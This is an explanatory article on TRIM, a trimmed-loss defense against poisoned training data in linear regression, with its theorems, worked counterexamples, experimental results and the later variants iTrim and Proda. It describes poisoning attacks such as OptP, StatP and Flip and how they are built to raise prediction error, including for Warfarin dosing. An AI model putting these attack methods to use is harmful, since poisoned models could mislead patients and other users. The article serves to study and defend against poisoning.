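# TRIM: a trimmed-loss defense against poisoned training data in linear regression

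## How poisoned data corrupts a regression, and the defenses that existed before TRIM

TRIM is a method for training a linear regression model on data that an attacker may have partly poisoned. It fits a model, keeps the points the model fits best, refits on those, and repeats. Six researchers published it at the 2018 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy: Matthew Jagielski, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru of Northeastern University in Boston, Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari and the Italian firm Pluribus One, and Chang Liu and Bo Li of the University of California, Berkeley.

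In a poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training data so that the trained model predicts badly. This can happen wherever a model retrains on data from outsiders. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, give the examples of security tools that learn from threat reports on VirusTotal, an online platform where attackers can also submit reports, and medical models that learn from sensor readings sent in by many participants. Most earlier research on poisoning attacks dealt with classifiers, which sort items into categories such as spam and legitimate email. The 2018 paper studied regression, where the output is a number.

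### Linear regression and its weak point

A linear regression model predicts one number, the response, from several others, the features. For a house, the features might be floor area and number of rooms, and the response the sale price. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: f(x) = w·x + b. The gap between a point's actual value and the model's prediction for it is the residual. Training means finding the weights and the constant that make this loss as small as possible:

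L = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w)

The first term is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared residuals over the n training points. The second is a penalty on large weights, which discourages the model from fitting quirks of the training data, and λ sets its strength. Four common methods differ only in the penalty. Ordinary least squares has none. Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights. LASSO uses the sum of their absolute values, which drives many weights to exactly zero, so it can also be used to select features, according to *Linear Models* in the documentation for scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library. Elastic net mixes the ridge and LASSO penalties.

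Least squares is vulnerable to outliers because it squares each residual. A single residual of 10 adds as much to the loss as a hundred residuals of 1, so the method will fit many good points less accurately to reduce one large error. Fischler and Bolles (1981), in *Random Sample Consensus*, gave an example with seven points. Six lie close to the line y = 0.92x, and the seventh, which they called a "poisoned point", is far to the right at (10, 2). Least squares on all seven gives y = 1.48 + 0.16x, which is nearly flat.

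Deleting the point with the largest residual and fitting again does not work here. The bad point has pulled the line so close to itself that its own residual is only 1.06, while the good point at (4, 4) has a residual of 1.89. Repeated deletion removes (4, 4), then (3, 3), then (0, 0), and the bad point remains after every round. The same problem can affect any defense that judges points by their residuals, including TRIM, because the poisoned data may already have shifted the line from which the residuals are measured.

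### The attacker in the 2018 paper

Jagielski and colleagues first rescale the data so that every feature and response lies between 0 and 1. The attacker adds p points to the n clean ones, with feature and response values anywhere in that range, but cannot change the clean points. Because no added point can lie outside the range, serious damage has to come from several points acting together.

Two easily confused measures describe the size of an attack. The poison ratio α is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, p/n. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, p/(n+p), which equals α/(1+α). With 1,000 clean points, 250 poisoned ones give α = 0.25 and a poisoning rate of 20%, while 200 give α = 0.2 and a rate of 16.7%. (The paper's text prints the rate as n/N, where N is the total number of points, but this is a slip for p/N.) The experiments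 use poisoning rates from 4%, or about 42 poisoned points per 1,000 clean ones, to 20%. The researchers argue that attackers in settings such as crowdsourcing can realistically control only a small share of the data.

The attacker wants to raise the error on all predictions. Attacks that corrupt only a few chosen predictions fit the same mathematical framework, but the researchers left them for future work. The paper considers two levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A black-box attacker knows the features and the algorithm but works from a substitute dataset. In both cases the attacker plans against ordinary training with no defense.

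The paper's strongest attack, OptP, uses optimization to find the poisoned points that most reduce the trained model's accuracy, and it can adjust response values as well as features. In the worst case, it raised the MSE to 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. It also did up to 6.83 times as much damage as a baseline the researchers adapted from an earlier attack on classifiers. In most tests, the attack was nearly as effective with substitute data as with the real training data, but for ridge regression on house prices, the resulting MSE was less than half of what the white-box version produced.

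StatP, the fast statistical attack, needs only estimates of the training data's mean and covariance and the ability to query the model. On the house-price data it took about a tenth of a second, while OptP took 337 seconds with ridge regression and 408 with LASSO. StatP was usually somewhat weaker than OptP, but in one case, LASSO on loan data, it beat OptP by 11%.

According to Jagielski and colleagues, both attacks produce inlier poison, poisoned points that resemble clean data closely enough not to stand out as outliers. They base their case against earlier defenses on this resemblance. But according to their analysis, a damaging point should also sit as far as possible from the regression line. Such a point can have ordinary features and still have a response that does not match them, and TRIM depends on that mismatch.

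The researchers examined how such errors in an unchecked model could affect patients on Warfarin, an anticoagulant. The model predicts each patient's weekly dose. With LASSO and a 20% poisoning rate, OptP changed the predicted dose by at least 139.31% for half of the patients and by at least 358.89% for a tenth of them. The researchers call such figures averages in their text, but their table gives quantiles. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a rise of 139.31% would bring it to about 72 mg. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the predicted dose still changed by at least 75.06% for half of the patients. The experiment used an existing dataset, so no one received these doses.

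### Four earlier defenses

Statisticians had studied regression with bad data for decades before 2018. *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, 1992, reprinted from 1964) described estimators that lie between the mean, which one extreme value can shift without limit, and the median, which it can hardly shift. Huber regression applies the same compromise to fitted lines. The loss is quadratic for small residuals but grows only linearly beyond a threshold, so a very distant point influences the fit no more than a moderately distant one. The method lessens the effect of outliers but does not try to filter them out completely, according to *plot_robust_fit.py*, an example file in scikit-learn.

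An attacker can still distort the fit. Poisoned points with residuals below the threshold incur the full squared loss. Each point above it has a capped influence on the fit, but the influence of 250 points pulling in the same direction still adds up.

The problem is deeper when the attacker also controls the features. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, proved that a single corrupted point can keep a broad class of methods from finding the correct set of features. The class includes methods that use convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no false minima), such as Huber's. Their construction needs a point with enormous feature values, which the 0-to-1 range in the 2018 paper rules out, so it does not prove that Huber regression must fail there. It does show that limiting the effect of residuals does not limit the effect of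 features.

Fischler and Bolles proposed RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, after their seven-point example. It starts from as little data as possible, which for a line is two points drawn at random. It passes a line through them and counts how many other points lie within a set tolerance. If enough do, it refits the line to the whole group, called the consensus set. Otherwise it draws again. The user has to choose the tolerance, the number of attempts and how large the consensus set must be. In the seven-point example, RANSAC easily recovers the six good points.

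The inlier count becomes unreliable when poisoned points fall within the tolerance, because they join the consensus set like any other points. A group of poisoned points that fit the same wrong line can raise that line's count.

The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. Fischler and Bolles calculated that if a share w of the points is good, it takes 1/wᵐ draws on average to get a sample of m points with no bad ones. At a 20% poisoning rate and with two points per draw, that is 1.6 draws. The Warfarin data has 167 features after preprocessing, so ordinary least squares needs a sample of at least 168 points, which would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ draws. Penalized methods such as ridge regression can start from fewer points, and Jagielski and colleagues tried starting samples of 25 points and up. Even with 25 points, only about one draw in 265 would be clean.

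RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) is a computer security defense that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues designed in their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* to protect SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from users' mail. RONI trains a small filter with and without each candidate email, compares the two filters' mistakes on 50 validation messages, and averages the results over five trials. It rejects the email if including it does marked harm. In tests against emails stuffed with a whole dictionary of ordinary words, each such email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cutoff separated the two perfectly. But RONI could not detect emails aimed at blocking one particular future message, because their harm did not show up in the data at hand.

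In regression, one poisoned point among hundreds barely changes the fit, so removing it barely improves the model, even when the poisoned points together ruin it. The validation set is also drawn from the same untrusted data. If it contains poisoned points, a poisoned training point may even appear to improve the model.

The fourth defense, the method of Chen and colleagues, is for sparse regression, where only a few of many features matter and the main task is finding them. Standard methods commonly rate a feature by its inner product with the response, which is the sum, over all data points, of the feature's value times the response. One huge product can dominate this sum, so Chen and colleagues drop the largest products, as many as there may be corrupted points, and add up the rest. They then keep the features with the largest trimmed sums. *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption*,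 the conference version of their work, which Jagielski and colleagues re-implemented, applies the same trimmed inner product to several standard algorithms, including LASSO.

Inlier poison is less of a threat to this method, at least in theory. The proof holds whatever values the corrupted points take, because any corrupted products that survive the trimming are no larger than the clean products dropped in their place. But the proof requires the clean data to have independent features that follow sub-Gaussian distributions, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as in a normal distribution. Real features are seldom independent. Larger houses have more rooms, for example, and when two features are correlated, each one affects the inner product for the other. Jagielski and colleagues could correct for features with different variances, but correcting for the correlations would have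 required a robust way to invert a matrix, which they considered beyond the scope of their work.

Chen and colleagues also studied a brute-force search that tries every subset of n points and every set of k features, and keeps the combination with the smallest error. TRIM has a similar objective, but does not limit the number of features. In a setting where the noise is as strong as the signal, they proved that an attacker with about 3n/(k+1) points can make the search pick a wrong set of features. For k = 10, that is an α of about 0.27. A subset of points that fits well can still include poisoned ones, although the result does not carry over directly to TRIM because, as they note, finding exactly the right features is a stricter goal than predicting with low error.

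### What the earlier proofs assumed

In 2017, Chang Liu, Bo Li, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Alina Oprea, three of whom later helped create TRIM, tried to rely on weaker assumptions in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*. They objected that earlier methods, including that of Chen and colleagues, assumed that features are independent and that their variance shrinks as the dataset grows. The objection about variance is not quite fair, because Chen and colleagues describe the shrinking as only a rescaling, but the objection to independence stands.

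Liu and colleagues instead assumed that the table of clean features is approximately low-rank, meaning that a small number of underlying factors accounts for nearly all the variation across its columns. Their method first recovers those factors from the poisoned data. It then runs a regression on them, minimizing the sum of only the n smallest squared residuals, so a poisoned point can influence the result only if it fits the model fairly well. They proved a limit on the resulting prediction error that rises as α approaches 1 and scales with the noise in the clean responses, so the attacker achieves nothing when there is no noise. The exact algorithm searches through subsets of the data and takes exponential time, so they also built a faster, practical version.

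The trimmed regression step predates TRIM and goes back at least to a 2016 preprint, *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, by the same four researchers. Jagielski and colleagues judged that real data does not usually satisfy the low-rank assumption either. They dropped the search for underlying factors and ran the trimmed regression directly on the original features.

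## The TRIM algorithm and what its two theorems prove

A defender who knew which points were clean could train on those alone. TRIM replaces this unknown set with the n points that best fit a single linear model. Jagielski and colleagues write the task as one minimization over two unknowns, the parameters θ = (w, b) and a set I of points:

minimize L(D^I, θ) over θ and I, where I contains n of the N = n + p training points

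Here D^I means the data points in I, and L is the penalized loss from ordinary training, computed only on those points. Poisoned points can end up in I if they lie close enough to the model, but the researchers reasoned that such points do little harm.

Ordinary training finds the best parameters for a known set, and sorting the points by residual finds the best set when the parameters are known. Finding both together is hard. Trying every set would take "N choose n" separate fits, which is about 10²⁷⁰ for 1,000 clean points and 250 poisoned ones. According to *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009), Giloni and Padberg showed that the version without a penalty on the weights is equivalent to a concave minimization problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and one is unlikely to exist.

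### The steps

TRIM therefore alternates between the two easy subproblems. Its inputs are the training data and the number of poisoned points, p, which together determine n.

1. Draw n of the N points at random.
2. Fit the model to them.
3. Compute the residuals of all N points under the current model, and select the n points with the smallest squared residuals.
4. Refit the model to the selected points and record the loss.
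5. Go back to step 3, unless the loss is the same as in the previous round. In that case, return the current model.

The penalty depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every set of points. Sorting by squared residual in step 3 therefore gives the set with the lowest loss for the current model. Step 3 ranks all N points each time, so a point that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next. TRIM always leaves out p points, even if nobody has poisoned the data.

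A real defender seldom knows p. Liu and colleagues faced the same problem with their own trimmed regression, and pointed out that a lower bound on the number of clean points is enough. Any clean points beyond that number count as poison that the attacker chose not to use. The same reasoning works for TRIM, though it then discards some good data. Setting p too low is more dangerous, because TRIM then keeps more than n points and some of them must be poisoned.

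### One good start and one bad one

A simple example uses a model with a slope and no constant, f(x) = wx, and four clean points on the line with slope 1: (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.8). The attacker adds one point at (1, 0), so α = 0.25 and the poisoning rate is 20%. Least squares on all five points gives a slope of 0.545.

TRIM keeps four points, so its random start omits one of the five. If it omits (0.2, 0.2), the first slope is 0.537. The poisoned point then has the largest residual, so TRIM drops it, and the refit gives a slope of exactly 1. If the start omits (0.8, 0.8), the first slope is 0.359. The omitted point then has a larger residual (0.513) than the poisoned point (0.359), so TRIM selects the same four points again and stops.

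| Point omitted at the start | First slope | Residual of (0.8, 0.8) | Residual of (1, 0) | Final slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.537 | 0.370 | 0.537 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.510 | 0.392 | 0.510 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.457 | 0.435 | 0.457 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.359 | 0.513 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(The table gives residuals without their signs.)

The slope of 0.359 is a local minimum, so no small change of slope lowers the trimmed loss, although a large one would reduce it from 0.090 to zero. TRIM also does worse here than no defense. Its model has an MSE of 0.123 on the four clean points, about twice the 0.062 from fitting least squares to all five points, because TRIM has discarded the clean point that did most to pull the fitted line upward.

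### Older versions of the same method

Statisticians knew about such bad starts long before 2018, because TRIM's objective without the penalty is an established estimator, least trimmed squares. Peter Rousseeuw described it in 1984 in *Least Median of Squares Regression*. The method in that paper's title minimizes the median of the squared residuals, which makes it very resistant to outliers but slow to become accurate as the data grows. Rousseeuw offered least trimmed squares, which minimizes the sum of a fixed number of the smallest squared residuals, as one of the remedies. Legendre had already advised, in his 1805 work on least squares, rejecting equations with inadmissibly large errors and solving for the unknowns with the rest.

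TRIM's loop is also familiar from FAST-LTS, an algorithm Rousseeuw and Van Driessen published in 2006 in *Computing LTS Regression for Large Data Sets*. Each iteration, called a concentration step or C-step, fits the model to the current subset, ranks all the points by squared residual, and keeps those with the smallest as the next subset. FAST-LTS is still the most frequently used algorithm for least trimmed squares, according to *Fast algorithm for sparse least trimmed squares via trimmed-regularized reformulation* (2024).

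Like RANSAC, FAST-LTS starts from many random samples that are just large enough to determine a fit. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, drew 500 samples of three points, ran two C-steps from each, and continued to convergence with the ten that had the lowest loss. At a 20% poisoning rate, about half of such samples would be clean. TRIM, by contrast, draws one sample of n points in its published form. With 1,000 clean points and 250 poisoned ones, that sample contains 200 poisoned points on average, so the first fit is about as contaminated as ordinary training on everything. In the five-point example, a few restarts would almost certainly be enough, because the good outcome can be identified by its lower loss.

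Five years before TRIM, Alfons and colleagues combined trimming with the LASSO penalty. Their objective is TRIM's LASSO objective multiplied by n. They proved that the weights stay bounded even if up to p of the N points are replaced with arbitrary values, whereas replacing a single point can make ordinary LASSO's weights arbitrarily large. This guarantee adds little in the setting of the 2018 paper, where every response lies between 0 and 1. Setting all weights and the constant to zero gives a loss of at most 1, so the penalty at the optimum cannot exceed 1, with or without trimming.

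Among methods that assume an attacker, the algorithm most similar to TRIM is TORRENT, from *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015). It alternates between the same two steps but begins with a fit to all the points, which in the five-point example leads to the correct slope. The attacker sees all the data before choosing which responses to corrupt and by how much, but cannot alter the features. Bhatia and colleagues proved that TORRENT converges to the true weights if the uncorrupted responses contain no noise and, roughly, no small group of points has too much influence on the fit compared with the others. For features from a normal distribution, their theorem covers corruption of up to 1/65 of the points, or about 1.5%, which is below the 4% at which the attacks in the 2018 paper start.

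Jagielski and colleagues said that trimmed losses in robust statistics had inspired their method. They claimed that their main contribution was applying trimming to regularized linear regression (regression with a penalty on the weights) under attack, and testing it on several models and real datasets. They cited none of the papers by Rousseeuw, Alfons or Bhatia and their co-authors. That earlier work already included the iterative procedure and trimming with a LASSO penalty. In their 2018 paper, Jagielski and colleagues combined these with an attacker who chooses both the features and the responses of the added points, and tested the result against attacks optimized to do damage.

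### Theorem 1: the algorithm stops

The first theorem states that TRIM ends after a finite number of rounds. Let Iₖ be the set that TRIM selects in round k, θₖ the model it then fits, and Rₖ the resulting loss. Then:

Rₖ = L(Iₖ, θₖ) ≤ L(Iₖ, θₖ₋₁) ≤ L(Iₖ₋₁, θₖ₋₁) = Rₖ₋₁

The first inequality holds because θₖ is the best model for the set Iₖ, and the second because Iₖ is the best set for the model θₖ₋₁. Neither step can raise the loss. If the loss stays the same, TRIM stops. If it falls, TRIM can never come back to an earlier set, because each set has only one minimum loss. The number of sets is finite, so the loop must end. (The proof in the 2018 paper has some of the indices wrong. Alfons and colleagues had already given this chain of inequalities correctly for the LASSO case.)

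The argument bounds the number of rounds only by N choose n, the same huge number as trying every set would take. In the experiments, TRIM needed at most a few dozen rounds.

Stopping does not show that TRIM has succeeded, since the run that ends at a slope of 0.359 satisfies the theorem just as the run that ends at 1 does. There can be many such stopping points. *BSA* (2010), which presents an exact algorithm for least trimmed squares, shows that every local minimum is an ordinary least-squares fit to one of the possible subsets. Newer methods still have this problem. The 2024 algorithm for the LASSO version is proven to converge quickly, but only to a local minimum.

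### Theorem 2: a bound on the error

The second theorem is about how good the solution is. Let θ̂ be the global optimum, meaning the parameters that achieve the lowest trimmed loss over all possible sets. Let D_tr be the clean data and θ* the model that ordinary training would produce from it. If α is below 1, there is a set D′ of (1 − α)n clean points for which

MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ L(D_tr, θ*) / (1 − α)

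The proof uses the fact that the clean data is one of the sets of n points considered in the minimization. The loss at the optimum is therefore at most L(D_tr, θ*), the loss of θ* on the clean data. The optimal set also has n points, of which at most αn are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean, and D′ consists of (1 − α)n of those. Since squared residuals and penalties are never negative, the squared residuals on D′ sum to at most n times the optimal loss, and so to at most n · L(D_tr, θ*). Dividing by the number of points in D′ gives the inequality.

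At α = 0.2, the factor 1/(1 − α) is 1.25, the figure Jagielski and colleagues quote. Their experiments go up to a poisoning rate of 20%, where α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. The factor grows without limit as α approaches 1, when half of the training set is poisoned. No method could do well beyond that point without further information because, as Bhatia and colleagues note, an attacker who controls half the points can make them fit a false model as well as the other half fits the true one.

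For ordinary least squares, the right-hand side is a multiple of the clean model's MSE. For ridge, LASSO or elastic net, it also includes the penalty, so the error could grow by a larger factor. The researchers acknowledged this but knew of no attack that would cause it.

Theorem 2 assumes nothing about the distribution of the clean data or how the attacker made the poison. Jagielski and colleagues call their results stronger than earlier ones for this reason, and it is an advantage over proofs that need independent features. But the earlier theorems guaranteed more, such as finding the right features or recovering the true weights. Theorem 2 bounds only the error on D′, and only for the global optimum.

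TRIM may not find that optimum. In the five-point example the clean model has no error, so the theorem requires θ̂ to have zero error on three clean points. A slope of 1 meets this requirement, but the slope of 0.359 that TRIM returns from the bad start misses all four clean points, so the inequality is false for that model. The 2018 paper states that the algorithm may miss the global optimum, although in one passage it describes θ̂ as the algorithm's output.

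### Clean points that the bound leaves out

The second problem affects the global optimum too, so more restarts would not solve it. The set D′ contains only the clean points that survive the trimming. TRIM has to discard a clean point for each poisoned point it keeps, and the theorem does not bound the error on the discarded clean points.

Suppose eight of ten clean points are at (0, 0) and the other two are at (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). Ordinary training on these ten points gives a slope of 0.95 and an MSE of 0.0005. The attacker adds two points at (1, 0), so α = 0.2. TRIM must leave out two of the twelve points. If it leaves out the poison, the loss is 0.0005. If it leaves out (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), the other ten points lie on a flat line and the loss is zero, so the flat line is the global optimum.

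Theorem 2 holds here because the flat line has no error on D′, which consists of the eight points at (0, 0), and zero is below the permitted 0.000625. But the flat line's MSE on all ten clean points is 0.181, 362 times the error of the clean model, even though it solves TRIM's objective perfectly. With no defense, ordinary least squares on all twelve points would have given a slope of 0.475 and an MSE of 0.046 on the clean data, about a quarter of the flat line's.

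Jagielski and colleagues interpret their theorem more generously. They write that, informally, it "essentially guarantees" that poisoning can raise the MSE by a factor of at most 1.25 when α is at most 0.2. In the example, α is 0.2 and poisoning raises the MSE by a factor of 362. Moving the clean point at (1, 0.9) up to (1, 1) would reduce the clean model's error to zero and leave the poisoned model's at 0.2, so no fixed factor can bound the increase for all datasets.

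They argue for the informal version on the grounds that the clean points all come from one stable distribution, so if α is small, any model's MSE on any choice of D′ must be close to its MSE on all the clean data. This would be reasonable for a random subset, but TRIM discards the points that fit worst. It therefore discards the clean points far from the attacker's line first, and the error on the clean points that remain is a poor guide to the error on all of them.

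A smaller α does not always help either. If only ten of 1,000 clean points carry information about some feature, ten poisoned points (α = 0.01) can be enough to replace them. Such features are common in real data. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, warned that standard robust regression might ignore a yes-or-no feature that is zero for 90% of the points and one for 10%. The datasets in the 2018 paper contain many yes-or-no features because the researchers turned each category, such as a type of house, into a column of zeros and ones. This expanded the house-price data from 81 features to 275.

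Ruling out such cases requires an assumption about the features, like the condition that Bhatia and colleagues impose. For a model with only a slope, the sum of the squared feature values measures how strongly a group of points determines the slope. The condition requires the largest sum for any group the attacker could corrupt, multiplied by about 2.41, to be smaller than the smallest sum for any group that would remain. In the twelve-point example, two points can have a sum of 2, and the other ten may also have a sum of only 2, so the condition fails. It also fails in the five-point example, but TORRENT still finds the right slope there, so the condition is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. An attacker who can choose feature values, as in the 2018 paper, can try to make the condition fail by placing points where they have the most influence.

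## How TRIM performed in tests, and two variants built on it

Neither theorem rules out a bad result, so the evidence for TRIM is mainly experimental. Jagielski and colleagues used three public datasets: Warfarin doses, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each and split them equally into training, validation and test sets, which gave about 467 clean training points per dataset. They then added poisoned points from OptP to the training data at poisoning rates of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20%, the last of which takes about 117 points. They compared the defenses by MSE for ridge regression and LASSO, averaged over five runs.

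They tuned the competing methods generously, keeping the best of five thresholds for Huber regression, the best of five starting sample sizes for RANSAC, and the best number of features from one to nine for the method of Chen and colleagues.

### TRIM against the older defenses

In the 2018 paper, TRIM's MSE stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in all cases according to the results section, but in "most" according to the discussion of Theorem 2. For LASSO on house prices, TRIM's MSE was 6.42% lower than the unpoisoned model's. The researchers do not explain this. TRIM may have dropped some unusual houses that made the clean model worse, but with 275 features and only 467 clean training points, chance could also have contributed.

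The older defenses sometimes increased the error. With ridge regression on house prices, the OptP attack raised the undefended model's MSE to 60.22 times that of the unpoisoned model. Huber regression's MSE was 3.28 times that of the undefended model, and RONI's was 18.11% higher than the undefended model's. RANSAC reduced the error, but its MSE was still 4.66 times that of the unpoisoned model.

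In the most favorable cases, TRIM's MSE was 1,295 times lower than Huber regression's, 75 times lower than RANSAC's and 71 times lower than RONI's. These ratios reflect both the damage from the attack and the faults of the other defense. In the RONI test, for example, a model with no defense would have had an MSE 60.22 times TRIM's, and RONI's MSE was 1.1811 times that, which gives the ratio of 71.13.

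The method of Chen and colleagues did so badly that the researchers left it off their graphs. At its worst, its MSE was 63,087 times that of the undefended model. The researchers blamed the method's assumptions about the features, which the real data did not meet, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would do on data that does meet them.

TRIM was also the fastest on both datasets for which the researchers gave running times.

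| Defense | House prices (seconds) | Warfarin (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| RANSAC | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Huber regression | 7.86 | 0.37 |
| RONI | 15.69 | 14.80 |

### Two advantages a real defender might not have

The researchers gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points. They also used this number for RANSAC, accepting a model only if it flagged fewer outliers than there were poisoned points. They did not give it to Huber regression or RONI, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven. But this cannot explain all of TRIM's lead, because RANSAC used the same number and still did up to 75 times worse.

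The choice of attack matters more. OptP targets ordinary training, so its points tend to lie far from the regression line. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the attack began by moving each poisoned response to 0 or 1, whichever was farther from its original value. Once TRIM has a roughly correct fit, such points have large residuals and are easy to discard. An attacker who knew about TRIM would have reason to choose points with smaller residuals, but the 2018 paper includes no such adaptive attack. Its 1% figure therefore applies when the defender knows the amount of poison and the attacker doesn't know about TRIM.

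### iTrim: estimating the amount of poison

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) objected to the first of these conditions in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*. They pointed out that someone who collects data does not know how much of it is poisoned, or whether any of it is. They argued that a usable defense should not depend heavily on guessing the amount correctly, and should not spoil a clean dataset.

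To measure the effect of a wrong guess for α, they poisoned the three datasets from the 2018 paper with α = 0.04 and ran TRIM with assumed values from 0 to 0.10. Error on separate test data was lowest when the assumed value was correct and rose on both sides of it.

With 1,000 clean points and 40 poisoned ones, TRIM discards about 20 points if the defender assumes α = 0.02, so at least 20 poisoned points remain. If the defender assumes α = 0.10, TRIM discards about 95 points, at least 55 of them clean. Those clean points may carry information that the rest of the data lacks.

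The usual way to choose a setting like this is to try several values and compare the results on validation data. Here the validation data may be poisoned too. Müller and colleagues therefore turned to the training loss, and called the resulting method iTrim, for iterative TRIM:

1. Choose a maximum plausible α and a set of evenly spaced candidates from 0 up to it.
2. Run TRIM with each candidate and record the training loss on the points it keeps.
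3. Find the first candidate at which the loss differs from the previous one by less than a threshold.
4. Run TRIM with that candidate.

Discarding poisoned points should lower the loss steeply, while discarding clean ones should barely change it, so a graph of the loss against the assumed α should have a kink at the true α. On Warfarin data with a true α of 0.04, the training loss fell by several orders of magnitude as the assumed α rose from 0 to 0.04, and was nearly flat after that. Test error was also lowest at 0.04. The researchers set the threshold at 0.001 and found that anything from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about as well.

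As printed, iTrim's rule slightly overestimates α. If the candidates are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 and the true α is 0.04, the loss first stops falling between the last two, so iTrim selects 0.06. On clean data it selects the second candidate instead of zero and discards a few good points. This does little harm if the candidates are close together.

A more serious limitation is that the kink was easy to find in these tests. The researchers used their own attack, Flip, which needs no access to the model. It takes records with responses near one end of the allowed range from a substitute dataset, keeps their features, and moves their responses to the opposite end. This produces some of the largest residuals possible. If the poisoned points had residuals closer to those of clean data, removing them would lower the loss more gradually, and iTrim might stop too early.

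The main experiment covered 26 datasets and seven regression methods. Four were linear: ridge, LASSO, elastic net and Huber regression. The other three, a neural network, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression (SVR), can fit curves. The researchers varied α from 0 to 0.10, gave TRIM a fixed guess of 0.14, and used the same value as iTrim's maximum. Both defenses reduced the damage. iTrim did better, especially when there was little poison, but its advantage shrank as the true α approached TRIM's guess.

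Because the guess used for TRIM was always too high, this experiment measures how much a bad guess worsens TRIM's results. It does not show that iTrim can beat TRIM when the guess is correct. iTrim also takes longer, averaging 1.6 minutes per dataset, although that average includes neural networks and datasets of up to 10,000 points. The delay hardly matters for a model trained once after months of collecting data.

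Müller and colleagues gave separate results for Warfarin with 2% poison. One dishonest contributor could have added about that much, because the dataset came from 59 contributors who supplied an average of 1.7% each. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the residuals.

| Method | Clean data | 2% poison, no defense | 2% poison, iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 |
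| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| SVR | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 |

The researchers counted a dose as acceptable if it was within 20% of the correct one. The attack reduced the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by a median of 21.07% across the seven methods. With iTrim, the median reduction was zero.

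Huber regression hardly needed iTrim, since its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46 under attack. In the 2018 tests, it had sometimes done worse than no defense. One likely reason for the difference is that the poisoning rate was only 2%, compared with 4% to 20% in the 2018 paper. The attacks also differ. Flip keeps the features of real records and changes only the response, which creates the kind of outlier whose influence Huber's loss was designed to limit. OptP also chooses the features, whose effect Huber's loss does not limit. Neither result alone shows how robust Huber regression is.

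### Proda: many small random starts

A second variant came from a group that included Alina Oprea, one of the six authors of the TRIM paper. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, which they revised in 2021, proposed Proda, a probabilistic defense algorithm. Instead of starting from one large random sample, as TRIM does, Proda draws so many small groups that at least one of them is almost certain to be clean:

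1. Choose a group size g and calculate how many groups are needed.
2. Draw that many groups of g points at random.
3. Fit a regression to each group.
4. For each fit, select the n points closest to it.
5. Refit to those n points and compute their MSE.
6. Keep the set of n points with the lowest MSE.

The number of groups follows from a short calculation. If r is the poisoning rate, a group of g points is clean with probability (1 − r)^g. The chance that all β groups contain poison is therefore (1 − (1 − r)^g)^β. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for β gives

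β = ln δ / ln(1 − (1 − r)^g)

Wen and colleagues used δ = 10⁻⁵. At that value and a 20% poisoning rate, groups of two points need 12 draws, and groups of six need 38.

Proda closely resembles FAST-LTS in design and deals with TRIM's bad starts. In the earlier five-point example, any clean pair of points gives the correct slope and a loss of zero, so Proda would almost always find the right answer. It would not help in the twelve-point example, where the wrong line has the lowest loss.

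### The dispute over running time

Wen and colleagues presented speed as one of Proda's main advantages. They wrote that TRIM can take exponential time in the worst case, while Proda takes logarithmic time. For a 20% poisoning rate, they put TRIM's worst case at 5⁸⁰ (about 8 × 10⁵⁵) seconds or more.

This figure comes from counting the possible sets of n points, which is also the upper limit in Theorem 1. No one observed TRIM running for nearly this long, and Wen and colleagues did not construct a dataset on which it comes near that limit. In the same table, TRIM takes 0.021 seconds on average, while Proda with groups of 50 takes 806.646 seconds.

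Even these times are estimates, which the researchers made by counting iterations and assuming a speed. Their text gives this speed as 1,000 iterations per microsecond, but the numbers in the table fit 1,000 per second, given that the formula yields 806,646 groups for g = 50 and a 20% poisoning rate. The iteration counts are more informative than the times. Proda needs 806,646 groups where TRIM needs about 21 rounds, or roughly 38,000 times as many iterations, and each group requires two fits.

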